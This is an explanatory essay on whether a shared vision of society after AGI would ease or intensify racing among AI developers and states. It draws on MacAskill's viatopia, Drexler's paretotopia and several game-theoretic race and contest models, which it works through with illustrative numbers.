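# Planning a shared vision of society after AGI: can it unite AI developers, or does it fuel an arms race?

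## What is a shared vision of society after AGI, and who wants one?

A shared vision of society after artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a description of a future that rival AI developers or states all prefer to the one they otherwise expect, and that each knows the others prefer too. Some philosophers, AI researchers and company executives want people to work on such a description before AGI exists. One hope is that rivals who want the same future have less reason to rush. Critics answer that rivals can't agree on such a future, or that describing it makes people want it sooner.

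Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans across all domains. Many writers on the subject expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, so "society after AGI" usually covers both.

In a race, each party speeds up or cuts precautions because it fears another will finish first. An arms race is a race between states seeking power over each other. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released twelve large models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, bringing their total for the year to 44, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* ("The AI race has sped up") in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). On 26 November, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI* (Parekh, 2026) gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models the same score and put the companies' annualised revenues at $81 billion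 and about $70 billion. On 20 November, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported a growing belief that both companies are close to recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor by itself, with some people expecting it by the summer of 2027.

### Vision, agreement, commitment

People often use "shared vision" to mean a vision, an agreement or a commitment. A vision describes the society someone wants to reach, and one person can have it alone. An agreement requires several parties to accept the same vision. A commitment requires a party to arrange things so that it would lose something by breaking its word.

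OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026 by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, offers a vision of a world in which AI keeps getting smarter while people keep their agency and their control over the future. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every leading lab should be willing to promise the same. This invites other labs to agree, but it becomes a commitment only if OpenAI would lose something significant by changing its mind. Altman and Brockman also admit that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and a vision is not yet shared if each lab holds it privately, unsure whether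 the others do too.

### The case for a waystation

William MacAskill has done the most to draw attention to the lack of a shared vision. He is a moral philosopher at Oxford and a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. In 2025 he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that companies were heading for AGI with no account of how humans would live alongside trillions of AI beings, and that he had no clue what a good version of that society would look like either.

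MacAskill gave a partial answer in *Viatopia*, published by Forethought in January 2026. The essay rejects two older attitudes to the future. One is utopianism, the attempt to work out an ideal end state for society and steer towards it. MacAskill objects that, from Plato onwards, people have designed supposedly perfect societies that their descendants found repellent. He reminded 80,000 Hours that every household in Thomas More's *Utopia* owned two slaves. He sees no reason why a utopia designed in the 2020s would age better.

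At the other extreme, protopianism, a word MacAskill takes from the futurist Kevin Kelly, holds that society should have no grand picture and should solve its most urgent problems one by one. Karl Popper recommended much the same approach decades earlier, calling it "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill has more sympathy for this, but thinks it fails when many huge problems arrive together and somebody has to rank them. For example, if people disagree over whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain security and wisdom first, solving problems in order of urgency doesn't help, because they disagree about which problem is more urgent.

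The time pressure matters to his argument. In the interview, he imagined the technical progress of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years, while people went on thinking at their normal speed. The Manhattan Project would start three months before Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last a little over a day. Institutions that got through the real century, often narrowly, would have a tenth of the time to respond.

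So he proposes aiming for a viatopia, an intermediate stage at which society is already "on track for a near-best future", even though nobody can yet say what that future looks like. He compares this to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but can still see that a good education will keep options open. A footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a "best feasible" outcome as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half the value of having that outcome for certain.

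In an invented example, the best feasible outcome scores 100, so the passing score is 50. A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth 0 scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0 = 54 and passes. If the bad future is instead worth −20, the score falls to 54 − 8 = 46 and the society fails, even though its chance of the good future is still 60%. Someone has to assign these scores, which makes the concept harder for rivals to share. MacAskill asks for the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign, but those probabilities don't determine how much each outcome is worth. Two developers with different values could both endorse "viatopia" and then disagree about whether a given society is one.

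What would a viatopia contain? MacAskill borrows from John Rawls, who called things such as health and freedom of thought "primary goods" because rational people want them whatever else they want. The equivalents for a whole society, he suggests, include:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technical capability
- enough coordination to avoid war and other contests that leave everyone poorer
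- the means to profit from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

He also lists conditions that help a society choose its direction: many futures still open, people able and willing to reflect on their values, debates that better arguments tend to win, decision procedures that help people get what they value, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. He calls the list provisional.

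Hardly anyone would object to the items, which makes them attractive as common ground but is also a weakness. A protopian could work for nearly all of them. The list also does not rank them for cases where they conflict, so a developer in a hurry can point to abundance while a cautious one points to catastrophic risk. The third item cannot be assumed at the start, because a shared vision among rivals would have to help produce it.

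MacAskill thinks a positive vision is urgent because, without one, society will end up with whatever markets and geopolitics deliver, and he sees little reason to expect that to come near the best available future. He asserts this more than he argues for it. In the 2025 interview he counted democratic business as usual among the possible forms of viatopia, on the view that a good future is easy to reach, so his own definition allows the default path to turn out well. Firms that have a vision also still compete. The argument shows at most that a vision is necessary, not that having one would change what anybody does.

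### Who else is asking

Between them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk promise cured diseases, better mental health, great prosperity and excellent education. MacAskill, who cites these promises, thinks they fall far short of a vision, because AGI will change how society works as well as how rich and healthy it is. Hopes for AI may even have become less ambitious. Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder write in *Positive visions for AI* (2024) that early thinkers about machine intelligence imagined enormous changes, and that the benefits people described became smaller as the technology came closer.

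*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 literature review on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the fullest guide to what people have proposed. It gives three reasons for wanting such visions. First, people who know what future they want can work backwards to the decisions and institutions that might lead there. Second, avoiding catastrophe is not enough, since a world could survive and still fall far short of what was possible. Third, constant disaster scenarios paralyse some people, who work better with something to aim for.

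All three reasons would hold even for a single developer with no competitors. The survey's later account of viatopia and similar ideas introduces the possibility that a vision might bring competing parties together. Supporters of these ideas hope that people with different values can all agree not to make permanent choices yet, while disagreeing about the rest. The survey sorts the proposals into five overlapping families.

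| Family | What it describes | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | Plenty makes fighting over shares a bad trade, and AI negotiators make deals cheap | People care more about how much they have than about who has most; nobody gains a dominating lead first; defence costs less than attack |
| Liberal pluralism | Communities follow their own ideals, and anyone may leave | Exit stays possible even when some parties are vastly more capable; all accept the framework |
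| Waypoint futures, including viatopia | Society keeps its options open and postpones permanent choices | Learning more is worth the delay; the institutions that keep options open do not lock in a future of their own |
| Cosmic bargains | Humanity accepts a limited share of the universe from its AI successors | Humans have leverage, or the AI systems have their own reasons to honour a deal |
| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want on reflection, and brings it about | AI can do this without distorting what people want; some method resolves the conflicts |

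Eric Drexler's argument that almost everyone could gain from AI belongs to the first family. Cosmic bargains describe an end state, while pluralism and the waypoint futures set out a process and leave the result open. Developers who disagree about the good life could more easily accept a process, though they would still have to trust whoever enforces it.

The survey mainly criticizes these visions because they tend to skip the transition. They describe a stable world but include little about the period in which AI is still advancing, the means of coordination are unfinished and power is unsettled. The survey raises the question of what would prevent a "last scramble" for position before the abundance arrives. This is the most serious gap for the question of racing, because such a scramble would be an arms race. In one attempt to fill it, the team behind the forecast *AI 2027* published *AI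 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, their best guess at how humanity should get through the creation of superintelligence. The first person to reply to a forum thread announcing it (Tremlett, 2026) asked who such documents are for, saying that politicians do not read them.

By the autumn of 2026, the demand for a shared vision had reached the AI companies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who leads a team called Strategic Futures at OpenAI, wrote in *These Parchment Barriers* that the team exists to work out how a free society should be restructured so that individuals keep their rights and agency. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving his own views, he argues that the technology industry does have a positive vision, pointing out that San Francisco is full of people building flying cars and fusion reactors. But he finds no account of the institutions: who decides, who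 owns, and how it will all work.

Ball also describes a future that many in the industry expect, in which machines gradually take over the running of companies and governments. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he told a Harvard audience in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) similarly quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI lab, who said that permanent human disempowerment was not his preferred outcome but that he saw no alternative. Two impressions of San Francisco are thin evidence for what an industry believes, but they show how a shared expectation differs from a shared vision. People who think an outcome is inevitable, but do not much like it, have no reason to slow down for each other.

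Rejecting that outcome does not supply a better one. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* says Ball's lecture offers mostly restrictions and little that anyone would want to live for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opposes handing the future to AI as firmly as Ball does, but he writes in *AI #197* that "‘Handover is not the plan’ is not a plan."

### Two chains of cause

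Even people who want a vision have worried about the effects of discussing one. On 14 July 2025, David Duvenaud, who holds a chair at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, and his colleagues held a workshop for researchers and policy experts on what stable societies might follow AGI. Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete with agents that only want to multiply. Morgan MacInnes argued that technological competition sometimes pushes states to treat their own citizens badly, and Liam Patell replied with a model in which two competing states can settle into a balance that protects welfare. The organisers' *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* called no proposed path especially plausible, and the best plan on offer was still roughly "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

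Duvenaud hoped the workshop would make more people see that there is "basically no plan or positive vision out there", as he says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. He feared it would instead suggest that experts had the matter under control, and nobody measured which effect it had.

He feared complacency. The dispute about racing is similar in that the two sides expect opposite effects from the same description of society after AGI. Supporters of a shared vision argue that if rivals hold a common picture of that society, each has less to fear from another's success, because the winner would build something close to what the loser wanted. Each could then test more and go slower. The opposing argument is that a vivid picture makes AGI seem more valuable, which strengthens the desire to own it or at least steer it. That attracts more money and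 more developers, and those already competing speed up.

Both chains can operate at once, even through a single document, because the first narrows the gap between winning and losing while the second widens the gap between having AGI soon and not having it. A vision of cured diseases and cheap energy, which is roughly what AI executives have offered, widens the second gap a lot but narrows the first very little, since it leaves open who will govern and who will get what. A vision that settled those questions would give a losing developer some reason for calm, but those are the questions rivals will find hardest to agree on.

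## Why do rivals race, and what could a common aim change?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how competition leads AI developers to take fewer precautions in *Racing to the Precipice*, and several later papers on AI races build on their work. They treat hostility between teams as one cause of danger and suggest "agreeing to common aims" as one way to reduce it. Their model gives a rough idea of how much that could help.

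### The race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

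The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is 10, a team that abandons every precaution gains only 1 point, and rivals are often several points apart, but when μ is 0.1, doing so outweighs any difference in capability.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

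Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All the teams then face the same choice and settle on the same s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. To find s, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
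2. Its own win is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain from cutting safety is therefore εse/μ.
3. If the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the loss. That gives se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en), as long as μ is less than en. When μ is en or more, cutting corners has no net benefit and every team chooses s = 1.

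When μ = 1, two teams with maximum enmity choose s = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If an agreement on common aims halves their enmity to 0.5, they choose s = 1 and the risk falls to zero. With five teams, the same agreement lowers the risk only from 80% to 60%.

The number of teams matters because a team's precautions only count if it wins, and a team with four rivals usually loses. Teams reach full safety once enmity falls to 0.5 if there are two of them, 0.25 if there are four, and 0.2 if there are five. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta alone make four. Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI developers, so the percentages are only useful for comparing cases. The model also assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other, so it doesn't cover a case where four labs agree and a fifth refuses.

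Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that states may dislike losing a race because they are already rivals, or because the technology would give the winner a lot of power over them. A shared vision mainly affects the first source of enmity. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Even bitter rivals, though, have little reason to cut corners on a new fighter jet, since coming second would do them little harm. With AGI, two states might like each other's idea of a good society and still fear what the other would do with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

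Other modelling also finds that hostility matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind avoids a risky technology until it catches up, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. A common aim may therefore do some good by easing hostility, even if the states remain rivals.

### What rivals learn by talking

Negotiations over a common aim would probably also teach the parties something about each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues found that this could make the race more dangerous. They solved their model again for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

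| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Teams are always safest when they don't know anyone's capability. Two hypothetical teams with an enmity of 1 and no such knowledge would face a 50% risk. Agreeing on common aims would cut that risk to zero if they stayed ignorant, but only to 42% if the talks also revealed everyone's capability. Revealing it is an information hazard, meaning that spreading true information does harm.

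The danger comes from learning that a rival is close. Suppose the leader has a capability advantage of Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can still win by setting its own safety a little below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where e is its enmity toward the leader. It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the highest safety the leader can safely choose is Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2, that limit is 0.2 at an enmity of 1, and halving the enmity raises it to 0.4.

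The table also shows that openness can reduce risk. Teams that already know their own capability face a 67% risk at full enmity. Reconciling halfway lowers it to 56% if they keep their capabilities secret and to 42% if they disclose everything. But disclosure can also increase risk. With μ = 2 and full enmity, two teams face a risk of 33% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. AI companies know a good deal about their own systems and can compare their rivals' benchmark scores, so complete ignorance is probably no longer an option for them, but they can still choose whether to reveal more than they already do.

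Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous depends on how much a small lead matters. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Their version adds luck, controlled by a number m called decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives its holder a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and a 99% chance when m is 50. In their main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Below that, public knowledge makes the race safer, because neither side can gain much by cutting corners and a side that sees it is far behind may stop trying.

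The paper uses the missile race of the 1950s as an example of secrecy making things worse. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented some of this. In the case of Sputnik, however, revealing information intensified the race. The Soviet launch showed that the two countries were in a close contest, and President Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite programme new priority. Both cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's model, so they do little to confirm it.

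Some experimental evidence goes against the idea that laggards calm down. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Players who were behind chose it more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. Laggards may not have calmed down because the game gave them a realistic way to catch up. If so, disclosure calms a laggard only when it shows that the race is already lost, and few AI companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue would conclude that from a benchmark table.

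Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology nears completion, when researchers understand what remains and extra effort more reliably produces progress. If so, talks that reveal capabilities would be safer early in the race than near its end.

### When the vision makes the prize bigger

Reducing enmity is the only effect of a shared vision considered so far. Critics worry that a shared vision also makes AGI look more valuable. The race model is badly suited to examining this worry because Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of success at 1, so their formulas have no separate variable for the size of the prize.

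It can, however, enter through enmity, e, which is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. Suppose a developer scores disaster at −10, losing at 0 and winning at 10. Its enmity is 10/20 = 0.5, and two such developers who know nothing about capabilities take full precautions when μ = 1. Then a vivid account of life after AGI persuades them that winning is worth 90, while losing is still worth 0. Enmity rises to 90/100 = 0.9 because they now believe they have more to lose by coming second, not because they dislike each other more. The risk of disaster rises from zero to 44%.

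The model also leaves out how much money and work each team puts in. Economists often study that with Gordon Tullock's contest model, in which a player's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total effort. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) calls this arguably the most popular model of winner-take-all contests.

Take two players. Player 1 puts in effort x and player 2 puts in effort y. The winner gets W, the loser gets L, and each unit of effort costs one unit of payoff. Player 1 therefore expects

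L + (W − L) · x/(x + y) − x.

Player 1 adds effort until one more unit raises the expected payoff by exactly one unit. Differentiating with respect to x gives (W − L) · y/(x + y)² = 1. The players are identical, so x = y. The equation then becomes (W − L)/(4x) = 1, so each player's effort is (W − L)/4.

Here is what that means for three invented prizes:

| Prize | Winner gets | Loser gets | Effort per player | Expected payoff after effort |
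|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, winner takes all | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Large, winner takes all | 100 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Large, shared | 55 | 45 | 2.5 | 47.5 |

A vision that makes the prize ten times larger makes both players race ten times harder. If it also persuades them to split the larger prize, with 55% for the winner and 45% for the loser, their effort returns to its original level. These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate anything about AI companies, but they show that a vision slows racing only if it shrinks the gap between the winner's and loser's shares by a larger factor than it enlarges the prize.

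If the prize doubles, effort falls below the level of the original winner-takes-all contest only if the loser gets more than 25% of the new prize. The loser needs more than 40% if the prize grows fivefold, and more than 45% if it grows tenfold. These payoffs measure how much each outcome matters to the players, so a smaller share of the money could be enough if extra wealth matters less to those who already have a lot. The loser also has to believe it will receive its share.

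The last column shows why rivals might still want to share. Before subtracting effort, a player expects 50 from either version of the large prize. Under winner takes all, each player puts effort worth 25 into racing. Sharing avoids nearly all of that effort, so both players would be better off if they could agree in advance to share.

Close rivals also compete hardest in this kind of contest. A derivation in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) implies that, in the simplest case, each side spends p(1 − p) times the gap in value between winning and losing, where p is one side's chance of winning. If that gap is 100, each side spends 25 when the odds are even and 16 when one side has an 80% chance. Two labs with equally good models therefore have more to gain from narrowing the gap between winning and losing than a clear leader and a distant follower do.

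The contest model leaves out the risk of disaster and the arrival of new competitors. A bigger prize may attract more players, which adds to total effort. With five identical players, total effort is 80% of the difference in value between winning and losing, compared with 50% for two. A description of the prize that reaches investors and governments could therefore speed up development even if existing competitors do not change their behavior.

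Competition is only part of the reason developers hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into parts due to the contest, discounting and shared hazard. Discounting means people prefer benefits now to the same benefits later. Shared hazard means a developer does not bear all of the harm it risks causing. A fairer split of the gains between winner and loser reduces the contest part. It does not make a developer less eager to cure diseases a year earlier, and an inspiring vision might make that developer less patient.

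A bigger prize could also make a race between states more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if every party places enormous value on being first, they will have less time for safety research, find it harder to cooperate on it, and keep more secrets. Officials might then accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because falling behind seems worse.

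### Two different games

Whether a shared vision can help also depends on what each rival would do if it trusted the other. Suppose two developers can each hold back or race. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A developer that holds back while the other races gets 0. If a developer trusts the other to hold back, its choice depends on whether it would get more than 3 by racing alone.

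If that payoff is 4, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). Both therefore race and get 1, although they could have had 3 if both had held back. Learning that the rival is trustworthy doesn't help, because racing against a rival that holds back gives the highest payoff.

If a developer that races alone gets 2, this is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each developer now prefers to hold back if the other does, but still races if it expects the other to race, so both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes the difficulty as one of trust and assurance: players who all want to cooperate may still go alone because that is less risky, even though the reward is smaller.

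A shared vision can help in a stag hunt. Each developer has much less reason to race if it knows that the other would prefer joint restraint, and knows that the other knows the same about it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a shared vision is not enough unless something also changes the payoffs.

Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-based tests for AI models, classes races for better capabilities as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is always the best choice. It disputes that view, arguing that racing is dangerous and makes opponents more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, because the race is so dangerous that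 even a state racing alone would do better by cooperating. It also doubts that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state thinks its survival is at stake. If that is right, cooperation has to wait until states already want it.

Greater danger weakens the incentive to race, while a greater value of winning strengthens it, so the same rivals could move from one game to the other as these change. Anyone who calls AI a prisoner's dilemma is therefore making a claim about how good it would be to win alone.

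### Shared upside

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, looked at what makes restraint more likely in either game. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They identify five factors:

- High trust: each company is more confident that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth more.
- Low exposure: a company loses less if it cooperates and the others don't.
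- Low advantage: a company gains less by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- Shared downside: the outcome in which nobody cooperates is worse.

A shared vision could affect several of these. In the stag hunt above, let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a developer holds back only if p is above 50%. Now suppose a common aim makes the rival's victory less frightening, so that holding back while the rival races is worth 0.8 instead of 0. The developer now holds back if p is above about 17%, needing much less trust because it loses less if the rival races. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, racing is still better at any p, even after this change.

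If a shared vision raises the value of joint restraint in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 5, and racing alone is still worth 4, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each developer does best to hold back if the other does. But most accounts of abundance after AGI describe benefits that a lone winner would also have. If the vision also raises the value of racing alone from 4 to 6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. For shared benefits to help, some of them must depend on cooperation, for example because safe AGI takes both companies' research or because the winner has promised to share.

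Askell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without numbers. They expect cooperation to be harder when winning is worth much more than losing. They also think rivals sometimes overestimate how much their interests conflict or focus too much on relative gains. Correcting such mistakes can help, in their view, and cooperation may depend on several parties knowing that they share a concern. This is probably the best argument for talking about a shared vision even before anyone can enforce an agreement, though it applies only when the developers' interests are closer than they think.

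They also warn against reading too much into a single round of a game. Companies deal with each other repeatedly, so one that breaks its word can expect retaliation later, and this repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like a stag hunt. AGI may weaken that protection, because a company that expects to gain an overwhelming lead has less reason to care about retaliation.

### The "suicide region"

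Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. He models two players who can each deploy AGI first. AGI is worth V if it is safe, which happens with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. The first to deploy, the leader, pays an investment cost I, and the follower gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are:

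- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player that expects someone to deploy compares the two payoffs. Such a player prefers to lead whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But leading has a positive expected value only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region. Players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it, because they expect to lose more if the rival goes first.

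For example, let π = 0.8, D = 100, I = 10 and S = 0, so the winner takes everything. A player prefers leading to following once V passes 12.5, but leading has a positive expected value only when V is above 37.5. If D rises to 1,000, the first threshold stays at 12.5 and the second climbs to 262.5, so a worse disaster makes the region between them larger.

Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they "fail to alter the underlying symmetric payoff structure". A shared vision made only of words has the same weakness. Sharing the prize does work in his model. With the numbers above, and D back at 100, giving the follower a 40% share eliminates the suicide region. As the disaster gets worse, the share needed approaches half.

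However, his argument against pauses assumes that the rival will accelerate, so a player can lead or follow but cannot choose a future in which both wait. He defends this assumption by saying that his model describes a race already under way. He contrasts his model with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, who study the choice before a race begins and find that cooperation can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of moving first.

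Adding the missing option to Tan's payoffs changes the picture. Suppose that both players get 0 if both wait, and that if both rush, each has an even chance of leading and only the leader pays I. With the same π, D and I as before, the payoffs are:

| Outcome for one player | V = 30, winner takes all | V = 50, winner takes all | V = 50, follower gets 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
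| It deploys and the rival waits | −6 | 10 | −6 |
| It waits and the rival deploys | −20 | −20 | −4 |
| Both rush | −13 | −5 | −5 |
| Kind of game | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Waiting is always better |

The first case, inside the suicide region, is a stag hunt. A player that trusts its rival to wait would rather wait too, so a pause with good assurance could hold. Raising the value of AGI from 30 to 50 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would race even if it were sure that its rival would wait. If the players share the larger prize, they no longer have a reason to race. This is a small invented example, but it shows how a vision could defeat its own purpose by convincing rivals who might have trusted each other to wait that the prize is large enough to race for.

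More elaborate models also leave some room for restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the firms are level and not too far ahead of safety research, they can both pause and let it catch up. Once they are too far ahead, they race. Under some conditions, permanent racing is the only stable outcome. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that in a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, high risk rules out perpetual racing, while low risk sustains it. This conflicts with Tan's result. Fudenberg and Koh's firms adjust their speed over time, whereas Tan's players decide only whether to deploy first. Hidden capabilities make it harder for Fudenberg and Koh's firms to keep to a slower pace, which gives rivals another reason to disclose some of theirs.

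Tan sees a limit to disclosure. A player that can confirm its rival is years away has time to be careful, but one that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. He therefore wants to combine monitoring with prize-sharing, so that a player who is about to lose can still expect a share of the prize.

Neither of these solves another problem in his paper, which he calls the saviour premium. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. With D = 100, going first seems to reduce its expected loss from a disaster by 10, which is as much as the whole investment cost in the example above. It would then prefer to deploy first even if AGI were worth almost nothing. Two developers could agree completely about the society they want and still race because each thinks the other's AGI is less likely to be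 safe. They would also need to agree on safety methods and be able to check that both are using them.

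## Can the prospect of abundance make sharing better than winning?

In these models, splitting the prize makes a race less intense, but a developer that expects to win still needs a reason to share. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that if AI makes everyone vastly richer, a fair share will be worth nearly as much as a dominant one, and aiming for it is much safer. He made this argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference in London, and in a 2024 essay with the same title.

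The title combines "utopia" with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler relaxes this slightly and calls an outcome paretotopian if it is a reachable future in which almost everyone is better off than now and almost no one is worse off.

### Growing the pie a thousandfold

Drexler starts with two actors who divide a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains, the other loses. He traces much of human conflict to tribes competing for land in this way, and he expects the effects to persist even if the competition disappears.

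Now suppose the total grows by half, from 1 unit to 1.5. Both actors can gain at once, but either can still gain more at the other's expense. An actor that takes 90% of the total has 1.35 units and leaves its rival with 0.15, much less than the half unit the rival started with.

After a thousandfold expansion, by contrast, an actor that takes 90% of the 1,000 units leaves its rival with 100, two hundred times what the rival had before. Both are far better off, and the difference between taking half and taking 90% looks small beside the gain from either. Drexler adds that other parties resist an actor that tries to take nearly everything, so "greed brings risk", and the actor endangers a huge gain to pursue a modest extra one. Its best policy is to aim for a division that the others find reasonably fair.

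For this argument, Drexler values resources on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

The following example illustrates the size of the effect, using Drexler's scale but invented odds. Two actors start with 0.5 units each. One of them can accept a guaranteed equal split of the future total or try to grab 90% of it. If the grab fails, that actor is left with its original 0.5 units.

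| | Total grows to 1.5 | Total grows to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.75 units | 500 units |
| Gain from an equal split, in doublings | 0.585 | 9.966 |
| Successful grab | 1.35 units | 900 units |
| Gain from a successful grab, in doublings | 1.433 | 10.814 |
| Extra gain from the grab | 0.848 | 0.848 |
| The grab pays if its chance of failure is below | 59% | 8% |

To get the last row, let q be the chance that the grab fails. With a total of 1.5, the grab is worth (1 − q) × 1.433, which exceeds 0.585 when 1 − q is above 0.585/1.433, or 41%. So the actor can tolerate a 59% chance of failure. With a total of 1,000, 1 − q must be above 9.966/10.814, or 92%, so the actor can tolerate only an 8% chance.

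An actor that takes 90% instead of 50% gains an extra 0.85 doublings in both columns, because 90% is always 1.8 times as much as 50%. But if the grab fails, the actor loses a little over half a doubling in the first column and ten doublings in the second.

Drexler also mentions that conflict could end in global destruction, which is much worse than returning to the start. If a failed grab left the actor with 1% of its original holdings, the thresholds would fall to about 10% and 5%. Grabbing would then be a bad bet for most actors even without much growth, and abundance would matter less.

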